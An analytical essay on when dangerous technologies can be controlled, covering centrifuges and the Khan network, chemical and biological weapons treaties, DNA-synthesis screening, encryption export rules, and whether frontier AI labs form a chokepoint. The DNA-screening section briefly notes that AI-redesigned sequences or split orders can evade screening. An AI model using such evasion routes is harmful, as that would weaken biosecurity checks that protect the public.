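In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) studied the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and argued that nearly every state could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or materials that exporters could control. He also spoke to technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to *3 Questions*, an MIT News interview with him. He thinks technology was once a real barrier, but that this barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

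According to Kemp's chapter in Sokolski's collection, seventeen of the twenty countries began with small, simple machines of a kind that export restrictions do not effectively control. Without foreign assistance, fourteen brought these machines to a standard suitable for making weapons. (Jenkins's review of the article gives thirteen, but Kemp and Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) both give fourteen.) Groups of 10 to 20 engineers built prototypes in one to two years. Australia's programme began in the 1960s with two engineers and had no more than six researchers in its first three years.

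These numbers are good evidence that a competent industrial country can develop centrifuges whether or not others sell it parts, but weaker evidence about other countries. The twenty include only countries that succeeded, so the count doesn't show how often an average country would fail. Many of them, including Germany, Sweden and Japan, were rich and had plenty of engineers. Kemp is extrapolating when he claims that many or most developing countries could do the same, though his claim is more plausible because engineering skills and tools have improved almost everywhere since the 1960s. The one to two years is the time to develop a prototype, and a plant takes longer.

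In the MIT News interview, Kemp says that the need to know how to run a research and development programme is still a barrier, and that Libya and possibly Iraq lacked this knowledge. He adds that controls on technology can make such internal weaknesses worse.

That is hard to reconcile with the bleakest version of Kemp's view. In Sokolski's book he writes that none of the supply-side options seems to offer any hope of success, and that reducing the demand for nuclear weapons may be the only way left. Nextgov reports a milder position, in which Kemp does not want to abolish the controls and thinks they still help to limit the spread of high-performance centrifuges and of other routes to the bomb. The milder version is easier to defend. His evidence shows that export controls cannot keep a capable country from making fissile material, but they can still delay it and force it to use poorer machines.

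### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, got around the controls as an insider. In the 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for Urenco, an enrichment company set up by Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. After India's 1974 nuclear test, he copied centrifuge blueprints there and took them to Pakistan. Pakistan used the blueprints, and parts from his European contacts, to build the plant that produced the uranium for its first bomb.

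According to Wood and colleagues, Khan later offered to sell old Pakistani parts and blueprints to Iraq, which suspected a trap and declined, and to Iran and Libya, which bought them. North Korea also received help. The suppliers' club had assumed that sensitive equipment came from a few advanced countries whose governments could refuse to sell it. Khan's customers instead bought from Pakistan, which had been a target of the club's export controls, through private dealers.

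Western governments also chose not to act on much of what they knew. Sokolski complains that the United States acted very late on what it knew about North Korea's enrichment programme and sat on its intelligence about Khan. According to Montgomery in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, American and British agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping equipment to Libya. They had penetrated his network so thoroughly that in 2003 they could follow parts from the factory to a German-owned ship and seize them. Governments had a reason to keep watching, because shutting down the network would have meant losing sight of its customers, but those customers kept receiving equipment in the meantime.

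Montgomery doubts that the network helped its customers much. The stolen plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and they came without their designers' know-how. Pakistan's engineers had been planning a simpler machine and lost time when they had to switch to Khan's. He notes that their design took about six years, compared with an average of two for simple home-grown programmes. Iran and Libya inherited the same troublesome machine. Because all the customers used the same parts, intelligence agencies learned what to look for and how to sabotage them. Montgomery even calls the net effect of the spread of centrifuges a non-proliferation success.

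He is persuasive about Libya, which never got a working plant and gave up its programme after the seizure, but less so about the other buyers. The claim that Khan slowed them down assumes that they would otherwise have run competent programmes of their own. Khan said that Iran and Libya lacked the infrastructure, trained people and know-how, which suggests that without his help at least one of them would have had no centrifuges for a long time. North Korea chose a better design and was probably making its own parts by 2009. Its first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so centrifuges did not speed up its first bomb, but they have since helped it make more.

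### Why so few countries have the bomb

Nuclear weapons spread more slowly after the 1970s and 1980s. If Kemp is right that the technical barrier fell in those decades, something else must have been holding countries back.

| Country | First nuclear test | Material in the first bomb |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Plutonium |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | Plutonium |
| Britain | 1952 | Plutonium |
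| France | 1960 | Plutonium |
| China | 1964 | Highly enriched uranium |
| India | 1974 | Plutonium |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Highly enriched uranium |
| North Korea | 2006 | Plutonium |
| Israel | None acknowledged | Plutonium, by most accounts |

Five countries tested a bomb in the first twenty years of the nuclear age, and only three more have done so in the six decades since. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only Pakistan used centrifuges to make the material for its first bomb. China enriched its uranium by gaseous diffusion.

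A government deciding whether to build a bomb has to weigh the weapon's value against the cost of making it and the consequences of getting caught, which may include lost trade, lost allies or an attack. Centrifuges greatly reduced the cost of making a bomb, but few countries responded by building one, so that cost was probably not what held most of them back. This inference is uncertain because the treaty and the suppliers' club arrived in the same decades and may have made up for the easier technology. But export controls can hardly explain the restraint of countries that already had centrifuges, and Kemp says most of them stopped short of a weapon.

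Many countries didn't want a bomb enough to build one. Montgomery lists Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany among those that explored the idea and went no further, and thinks that Brazil and Argentina stopped somewhat later because they had no clear reason to continue. He admits that a lack of motive is difficult to study. Inferring it from the fact that a country stopped would make the explanation true by definition. Switzerland and Sweden also lost interest partly because of the cost of a bomb, so weak demand and expensive supply are hard to separate.

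Alliances also reduced demand for nuclear weapons. Kemp argues that a country without a serious threat to its security would rather keep its economic and political ties than have a bomb, and many countries at risk of attack could rely on American protection. The United States used this dependence to make South Korea and Taiwan give up their weapons programs, but it had no comparable leverage over North Korea.

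The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably also matters, because a government is more willing to do without a bomb if its neighbours have promised to do the same and inspectors are checking. In 2014 Jenkins counted only nine members known or suspected to have worked secretly on nuclear weapons after joining, and said that all but Iraq and Syria had given up well short of a weapon. His count overstates the treaty's success. North Korea joined in 1985, broke its obligations, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a bomb three years later.

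Other countries wanted a bomb but mismanaged the attempt. The political scientist Jacques Hymans argues that rulers who treat the state as their own property tend to ruin their weapon programmes by interfering with the scientists and engineers. Montgomery draws on Hymans and on others who have found that such regimes, except military ones, seem to try for nuclear weapons more often than other governments but succeed less often. They are also more likely to seek foreign help and less able to use it.

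Export controls need to stop or delay only the few governments that want a bomb, not countries like Sweden or Japan that could build one but don't want to. Several of the governments that do want one have been poor at running long technical projects. A refused shipment that a German engineer would work around in a month may hold up a badly run programme for years. Supply-side controls are therefore worth more than Kemp's fourteen countries suggest, although Pakistan and North Korea show that a government with enough determination can get past them.

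### Iran since 2025

Iran was close to having a bomb for longer than any other country. Khan's network supplied its first centrifuge blueprints and parts in 1987, and Iran hid the programme from inspectors for more than fifteen years, until outsiders revealed it in 2002. In 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its enrichment and keep only a small stock of enriched uranium. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and in 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, far beyond what a power station needs.

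By June 2025, according to the IAEA, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs by the agency's measure if enriched further. In the atom count above, uranium at 60 per cent has fewer than two atoms in total for every atom of uranium-235, so hardly any of the enrichment work remained, and a shortage of material no longer kept Iran from building a weapon.

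The inspectors measured Iran's uranium stock as it grew and published the figures every few months. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's governing board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June American aircraft bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran then shut inspectors out of the damaged plants. The agency could no longer say where the uranium was, and still could not when the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026.

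Bombing is also a supply-side control, with the same weaknesses as the others. It destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges but not the knowledge of how to build them, and a few hundred kilograms of uranium takes up little space. The bombing also deprived the outside world of its best information about how much material Iran had.

By the time of the second attack, Iran had been working on centrifuges for 39 years and had not tested a bomb. Sabotage, sanctions, the 2015 agreement and Khan's poor machines all contributed to the delay, but in the last few years Iran's leaders also chose to stop just short. In 2014 Kemp wrote that most capable countries found that position satisfactory, but warned that they could change their minds if events made them feel less safe. Since Iran stopped short and was attacked twice, while nobody has attacked North Korea since it went ahead, other governments may well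 conclude that stopping halfway is the dangerous choice.

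## Conditions for control, tested on chemical weapons, genetic engineering and encryption

Nuclear weapons are a single case, and an odd one, because so few materials can sustain a chain reaction. Researchers who want to know what makes a technology controllable have therefore compared them with other technologies that governments or scientists tried to restrain. Six conditions for success come up repeatedly:

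1. Only a few suppliers can provide something that the technology needs.
2. Outsiders can detect that someone is working on it.
3. Outsiders can tell a permitted use from a forbidden one (distinguishability).
4. The rest of the economy makes little use of it.
5. Those who would have to hold back agree that the harm is grave.
6. Governments have time to build institutions before the technology spreads.

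Two of the conditions, few suppliers and detectable activity, restate tests for a chokepoint. The other conditions affect whether governments can agree to use a chokepoint and then keep to the agreement. Detection and distinguishability are easy to confuse. For example, a satellite can detect a pesticide factory, but its photographs don't show whether the factory also makes nerve gas.

A technology is easiest to change before anyone knows what harm it will do, which is also when agreement on controlling it tends to be hardest to reach. Vermeer (2024) calls this the Collingridge dilemma in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND.

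### Why some agreements fail

The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe offer the best-developed theory of distinguishability and economic use in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They start from a problem facing any two governments negotiating over weapons. Each needs to see enough of the other's activities to catch cheating, but neither wants to give away other secrets in the process.

If the forbidden version of a technology looks like the permitted one, inspectors have to look closely. If the technology is also in use throughout the armed forces and the economy, which Vaynman and Volpe call high integration, a close look reveals much that has nothing to do with the agreement. They call the combination of these two conditions the "dead zone", because any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating is too revealing to accept.

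Nuclear technology can be controlled even though its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, because it stays in a few specialised places. In 1967 West German officials worried that international inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets for Moscow, but they raised no concern about inspections exposing the rest of the country's defences.

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe took 24 technologies with which states have armed themselves. Some changed character over time, which gives 29 episodes. They judged distinguishability by whether the military and civilian versions look alike, develop along the same path, turn up in the same places and convert quickly from one to the other. They judged integration by range of uses and cost. By their own ratings, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately, five are neutral and none contradicts it. Counting the episodes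 in their data that produced any agreement gives this:

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | 2 of 2 | 16 of 16 |
| Hard to distinguish | 3 of 6 | 1 of 5 |

Governments reached some agreement on all 18 technologies that were easy to distinguish, but on only four of the 11 that were hard to distinguish. Victors imposed three of the 18 agreements on defeated countries. The evidence on integration is much weaker, because the difference between three in six and one in five could easily be due to chance. Some failures also have simpler explanations. Vaynman and Volpe count the lack of any agreement to limit motor vehicles as strong support for their theory, but probably no government wanted one.

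Rockets and satellites are better evidence, because both changed while the same two governments were negotiating. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so Washington asked to inspect both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch pads. The Americans dropped their demand for inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit long-range missiles. Satellite cameras had also improved, but a 1971 American intelligence estimate emphasized the physical differences between the missiles and the space rockets.

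In 1967 governments banned nuclear weapons from orbit without providing for inspections, because American analysts thought a bomb in orbit would be extremely hard to conceal. Anti-satellite weapons were harder to identify, because by the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned anti-satellite weapons. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a full ban and that inspections might give away too many secrets. The two countries signed a missile agreement in June 1979 while their satellite talks were making no progress, so rivalry between them can't explain the difference.

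### Chemical weapons

Chemical weapons came out of ordinary industry. The German army used chlorine, which dye makers handled in bulk, at Ypres in April 1915. In 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, was looking for an insecticide when he discovered tabun, the first nerve agent. British chemists working on pesticides in the early 1950s found the compounds that led to VX, a deadlier nerve agent. The contributors were thousands of industrial chemists in many countries, most of them working on dyes or pesticides, and nobody could have stopped their work without stopping the chemical industry.

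Precursors, the chemicals from which a factory makes the finished agent, are the best candidate for a chokepoint. Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s, and it bought much of the material and equipment from Western companies, ostensibly to make pesticides. In 1985, after UN experts had confirmed the attacks, Australia brought together the main exporting countries.

The resulting club, the Australia Group, now consists of 42 countries and the European Union. Its members require a licence for exports of listed precursors and of equipment such as corrosion-resistant reactors. They also tell one another when they refuse a licence, so that the buyer cannot simply go to another member. The group came too late to stop Iraq, which was still using gas in 1988.

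The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the weapons themselves and sorts chemicals into three schedules:

- Schedule 1 covers warfare agents and a few close precursors with hardly any peaceful use. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment.
- Schedule 2 covers chemicals that have some commercial uses, but not in very large quantities.
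- Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a gas of the First World War that now goes into plastics. Governments must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of one a year, and inspectors may visit those that make more than 200.

The schedules determine what inspectors look at, but the ban covers any toxic chemical that someone makes or keeps for use as a weapon.

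Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit industrial sites. A government that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection at 12 hours' notice, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compares five security agreements. The accused government can't refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's 41-member council (31 votes) can stop the inspection. Wasil and colleagues think this power has been crucial to the treaty's effectiveness. It may have deterred some cheating, but that is hard to show because no government requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

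The treaty's largest achievement is the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes of declared agents, the last of which the United States destroyed in July 2023. Inspectors can evidently confirm that a government has disarmed when it is willing to do so, but they can do much less if it refuses.

Syria joined the treaty in 2013, when the United States was threatening air strikes over a sarin attack that had killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, then used sarin again, along with chlorine. Chlorine is not on the treaty's schedules because waterworks everywhere need it. The OPCW suspended Syria's rights as a member in April 2021, but Wasil and colleagues note that Russian vetoes in the UN Security Council helped leave the matter unresolved. The government that took over in December 2024 has promised to cooperate, and the OPCW has since cited more than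 100 suspected sites.

Chemists can also get around a list of controlled chemicals by designing new ones. Soviet scientists secretly developed a family of nerve agents, the Novichoks, that were not on the treaty's schedules when it took effect. Governments added them only in 2019, a year after one was used to poison a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England.

Control has mostly limited who has chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, and investigators have blamed very few governments for chemical attacks since 1997. Precursor controls have probably delayed some programmes, but they never came close to stopping people from making the weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made its own sarin and killed 13 people with it on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Weak demand also helped, because troops with masks and suits can survive a gas attack, so an army with better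 weapons loses little by renouncing gas.

### Genetic engineering from Asilomar to Biopreparat

Genetic engineering began with a much smaller group. In the early 1970s, biologists in California, including Paul Berg, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms. Scientists feared that bacteria carrying this recombinant DNA might escape and give people cancer. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked biologists everywhere to put off certain experiments until an international meeting had considered the risks.

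About 140 people, including lawyers, journalists and five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, in February 1975. They agreed to lift the pause and to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories, or bacteria too weak to survive outside. Vermeer quotes Berg's later recollection that academic and industrial laboratories had universally observed the pause.

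The nearest thing to a chokepoint was research money, since nobody at Asilomar controlled a scarce material. The US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976, and a laboratory that broke them risked its federal grants. The pause delayed some research by about seven months, and the guidelines then limited how scientists could do it. The institutes relaxed the guidelines within a few years, when the feared harm did not appear. Biologists gave up very little, since nearly all of them eventually got to do their experiments.

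A later attempt at restraint was less successful. By 2015 a precise new tool called CRISPR had made it feasible to edit the DNA of human embryos, and scientists called for a moratorium. In 2018 a Chinese researcher announced the first babies with edited genomes. Other researchers had known of his work and had not stopped him, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. In Vermeer's account, the community of 1975 was small and argued about narrow questions of safety, while embryo editing involved more people, more money and ethical questions they could not agree on.

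The Asilomar organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. These were already the subject of a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975, a month after the meeting. The convention bans their development, production and possession but has no inspectors.

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official custodians, but in 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a secret weapons programme under civilian cover. According to Wasil and colleagues, Biopreparat employed more than 50,000 people, produced enormous quantities of pathogens such as anthrax and smallpox, and prepared some of them for delivery by intercontinental missile. The Soviet delegation at Asilomar joined a consensus on careful research while its government was building up this programme.

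Western governments had early reason to suspect a Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The programme's full scale came out only through defectors, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

Wasil and colleagues attribute the treaty's failure to its lack of inspections and its reliance on self-reporting by governments. Inspections might not have been enough, though. In January 1991 British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites and left convinced they had seen a weapons programme, but their hosts had a civilian explanation for almost everything.

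In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the treaty. The US negotiator argued that a country that cheated could still hide work at sites nobody had to declare, and the US government also worried that inspections would expose trade secrets. Both problems in Vaynman and Volpe's theory were present, so the theory predicts the rejection well.

It has more trouble with the contrast between biological and chemical weapons. Vaynman and Volpe put biological weapons since 1953 in the dead zone. They give chemical weapons the same scores (hard to distinguish, few military uses, very wide civilian use) but class them with the niche technologies. If chemical weapons moved to the dead zone, the rate of agreements there would rise to two in six, compared with two in five for hard-to-distinguish niche technologies, and integration would hardly seem to matter.

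The most likely reason one treaty has inspectors and the other doesn't is quantity, not these scores. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, and inspectors can look for a stock that large. But a government can destroy its stock of bacteria before a visit and grow a new one from a single vial.

### DNA-synthesis screening in 2026

Biologists now order DNA online by sending a company the sequence they want. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), a post by the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, calls synthetic DNA and RNA an "outstanding" chokepoint for governing biotechnology. A company that screens its orders compares each one with a database of dangerous sequences. If it finds a match, it checks who the customer is and what the DNA is for.

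Screening began as a voluntary practice. Gammack, an industry executive, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a company that skips the checks may win the order. He also warns that AI can redesign a dangerous sequence so it no longer resembles anything in the screening database.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes it. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of a DNA sequence), using software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least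 eight years. A benchtop machine must refuse any job that the screening software has not authorised. Buyers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

As with the 1976 guidelines, the government's leverage comes from its grants, so the rules don't cover privately funded buyers. A July 2026 policy against dangerous experiments on pathogens has the same limit. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), the government concedes in the policy that only new legislation could stop all such work.

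*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The United States issues new rules on synthetic DNA") (王, 2026) relays further objections from scientists. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) warns that somebody could split a dangerous sequence into short orders from different suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy applies only in the United States and doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use. She adds that there are many ways to modify DNA without synthesising it from scratch. If she is right, synthetic DNA fails the first test of a chokepoint, which is whether every known route requires it.

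Even so, screening could catch many people who lack the skill to use another route. Monrad and colleagues want more than 80 per cent of companies to screen by 2030, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent screen and nine in ten of those pass the tests, 72 per cent of companies would stop a dangerous order. The chance that four companies picked at random would all stop it is only about 27 per cent. But each company that stopped the order might also report the buyer to the authorities, so screening may work better for observing buyers than for denying them DNA.

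Congress could close part of the gap. One of two pending bills would have the Commerce Department require gene-synthesis companies to screen their orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have signed an open letter asking for such a law, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own efforts. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want to sell in the United States.

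### Encryption

Before the 1970s hardly anyone outside government needed strong encryption. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford described public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the recipient's private key can decrypt it. Strangers can therefore communicate securely without first meeting to agree on a key. Three researchers at MIT produced a practical version the following year. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had found the main ideas in the early 1970s and kept them secret, but this delayed their spread by only a few years because the Americans worked them out independently.

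The US National Security Agency (NSA) feared losing the ability to read the foreign communications it intercepted. It tried and failed to get the National Science Foundation to stop funding cryptography research. In 1977 an NSA employee warned the main association of electrical engineers that a symposium on the subject might violate arms export rules. Vermeer recounts that the agency then began talking openly with academics and won agreement that some review of their research was legitimate. That agreement faded once banks and online shops also needed encryption.

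The government tried to use the export of American products as a chokepoint. It classed strong encryption as a munition and generally refused export licences unless the key was short or the authorities could get a copy. In the early 1990s the usual limit for mass-market software was a 40-bit key, which allows about 1.1 trillion possible keys. In 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley found such a key in three and a half hours by trying possibilities on about 250 computers. Within the United States, people could buy software with 128-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so finding a 128-bit key at the same speed would have taken about 10²³ years.

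Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, showed how easily one person could get around the export rules. In June 1991 he released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program that gave ordinary computer users strong email encryption. Others put it on the internet, and it soon reached users abroad. Federal investigators pursued Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published the program's code as a book. The export rules did not apply to printed books, so a reader abroad could buy one, scan the pages and run the program.

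In April 1993 the Clinton administration tried a different chokepoint, hardware. It proposed that makers of secure telephones use the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of that key. An officer with legal authority for a wiretap could collect both halves and decrypt the call.

The chip attached a data field to every call so that officers could identify the chip and recover the key. A 16-bit checksum was meant to show that the field was genuine. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a user could make a false field pass the check by trying random values. There were only 65,536 possible checksums, so this took less than an hour. Weak demand was a bigger problem for the scheme. Few customers wanted a telephone whose keys the government held when they could buy one without that feature, and foreign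 customers had even less reason to want one, so the government was almost the only buyer.

In 1996 a National Research Council committee concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Courts were beginning to treat computer code as protected speech. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, so American exporters were losing sales to competitors that the US government could not regulate. In January 2000 the government let companies export retail encryption of any strength after a single review.

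Vermeer thinks the controls very likely limited the spread of strong encryption around the world, though the users who worried the NSA most could still get it. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, so the controls kept encryption weak for ordinary users abroad but did little to hinder a careful spy. This was still useful to an agency that collects communications in bulk. The controls also did lasting damage to security, because engineers built the weak export keys into common standards. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still make many websites fall back on those keys.

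Vaynman and Volpe leave encryption out of their data because it supports weapons without being one. They add that there have been no international agreements to limit the technologies they exclude, but the Wassenaar Arrangement is a weak exception. This export-control club, which Wasil and colleagues also study, has had encryption on its lists since it began in 1996, and Vaynman and Volpe elsewhere count such clubs as agreements. The exception is weak because each member decides for itself how to apply the lists.

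### How the cases compare

The table scores these cases and nuclear weapons on the six conditions. It separates recombinant DNA research from biological weapons because their results differed so much. The scores are judgements, and some could reasonably be a step higher or lower.

| | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Biological weapons | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
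| Few suppliers | Until the 1970s | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Detectable activity | Mostly | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Distinguishable uses | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Little use in the economy | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Agreement on grave harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time for institutions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Result | Limited who has them | Limited who has them, with breaches | Delayed, then limited how | Limited some states, with massive cheating | Delayed for ordinary users |

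Nuclear and chemical weapons score "partly" on distinguishability because the plants are ambiguous but the end products are not. Uranium enriched to 90 per cent has few peaceful uses, and an artillery shell full of sarin has none. With biological weapons, even the end product can be ambiguous, since a flask of anthrax could be for a weapon or a vaccine.

Encryption is the only case without agreement that the harm is grave. Opponents of export limits argued that encryption protects the public, which nobody argues about nerve gas, and the government's own advisers came to agree with them. Biological weapons show that agreement about the harm is not enough if cheating is hard to detect. Chemical weapons suggest that control is possible despite heavy use in the economy, provided that there is some physical material to count. These readings are tentative. Six yes-or-no conditions allow 64 combinations,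 and the table has only five cases, so it can't separate the effect of one condition from that of another.

Vermeer's RAND report compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and reaches similar conclusions. He finds that physical things are much easier to govern than knowledge or software, and that control depends on lasting agreement about norms. In his table, nuclear technology poses security risks, has both civilian and military uses, has high barriers to entry and relies on physical assets that governments can control. Encryption shares only the security risks and the dual uses.

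Vermeer's favourable view of genetic engineering depends on where he draws its boundaries. He codes it as not dual-use, based on policy at the time of Asilomar, and sets biological weapons aside, although the Soviet bioweapons programme Biopreparat already existed by then. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* describes today's synthetic DNA as having dual-use potential. If biological weapons are included, genetic engineering is a much less encouraging precedent.

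Wasil and colleagues study the nuclear, chemical and biological treaties, the START agreements on American and Russian missiles, and the Wassenaar Arrangement. Their main lesson is that verification is essential. The chemical and biological cases support this, but Vaynman and Volpe's data suggest that it holds only for technologies whose military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe list eight kinds of weapon that governments agreed to limit without inspecting one another. Under the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, for example, each country relied on its own intelligence, because guns and armour make a battleship hard to mistake for a cargo ship.

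### Technologies that never make the list

All three studies choose their cases in ways that affect their conclusions. Vermeer chose his four technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI, and partly because they differ from one another. Wasil and colleagues looked only at agreements that exist, so their study can't show why others never came about. Vaynman and Volpe avoid that problem by including failed negotiations, but their data cover only technologies that states have armed themselves with.

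Technologies that everyone abandoned early are therefore missing. Suppose governments tried to restrain ten weapons, abandoned five before anyone built them, and succeeded in restraining two of the other five. A study of only the five that states built would find a success rate of 40 per cent, when the true rate was 70.

The bias could also be smaller than that, because people abandon many technologies for reasons unrelated to restraint. Around 1950 the United States tested weapons designed to scatter radioactive material, and Iraq tested one in 1987. Neither country put them into service, most likely because they worked badly. Counting such cases as successes would make control look easier than it is.

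These comparisons also leave out cheating that was never detected. The Biological Weapons Convention would look far more successful in all of them if Pasechnik and Alibek had not defected and revealed the Soviet weapons program.

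## Whether a few frontier AI labs form a chokepoint

American export rules could not contain encryption because the mathematics was public and anyone could copy the software. Much of what goes into a frontier AI model is also public. If the frontier labs are a chokepoint, it must be because of what they keep private, mainly unpublished methods and the weights of their strongest models. To count as a chokepoint, the labs would have to pass the same four tests as uranium ore.

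### A public science with private leaders

The research behind today's models is about as scattered as the physics behind the bomb. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, at universities in San Diego and Pittsburgh, popularised backpropagation, the usual way of calculating how much each weight in a model contributed to an error. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio, in Bremen and Montreal, introduced attention, a technique for determining which parts of a text matter most for the next word. Three years later, eight researchers at Google published the design of the transformer, a model built entirely around attention. Nearly all current language models descend from it. Academics and companies train models with free software such as PyTorch, which Facebook released in 2017.

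AI labs published less about their models as the models became valuable. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size (175 billion weights) and described its training data. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the size, hardware, training compute and data, citing competition and safety. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists a training compute estimate for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model from January 2026, but none for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

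Secret methods don't stay exclusive for long, though. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering), several rivals built their own within months, some using several times less compute. They didn't have OpenAI's method, but it helped them to know that one existed, just as it helped the Soviet Union a great deal to know that an atomic bomb would work.

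The companies near the top are all American or Chinese, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In spring 2026, models from four American companies scored between 155 and 159: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Meta's Muse Spark. The margins of error are too wide to rank these four reliably. Three Chinese companies came next, with Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at 152 and models from Alibaba and Z.ai at 150.

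By September, the newsletter writer Alberto thought OpenAI and Anthropic dominated progress at the frontier and that others would find it hard to catch up (*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). If so, the place to look for a chokepoint would be these two companies, both in the same country.

### Four ways to get a capability

The tree for the bomb ended in a physical object. For AI, the more useful question is how somebody comes to have a capability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws as well as an expert can. There are four routes:

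capability = training OR copied weights OR distillation OR open-weight release

training = methods AND data AND staff AND compute

copied weights = somebody else's trained model AND (theft OR leak OR sale)

distillation = answers from a stronger model AND a weaker model to train AND some compute

open-weight release = another developer able to train the model AND willing to publish it

Distillation here means that a developer puts many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The tree leaves out people who only rent a model over the internet, because the owner can cut them off.

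Every route to a capability except training starts from a model that somebody else has already trained. A capability that no model has yet can therefore come only from training, and the developers who could soon train a model with it form a cut set. If they all hold back, nobody has the capability until another developer catches up. Once one model has it, the other routes become available, and anyone who wants to stop it from spreading has to block all four routes.

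| Route | What the leading labs can do about it |
|---|---|
| Training | Stop their own training and keep their methods secret |
| Copied weights | Guard their own weights |
| Distillation | Block suspicious customers or keep the strongest models off the market |
| Open-weight release | Decline to publish their own weights |

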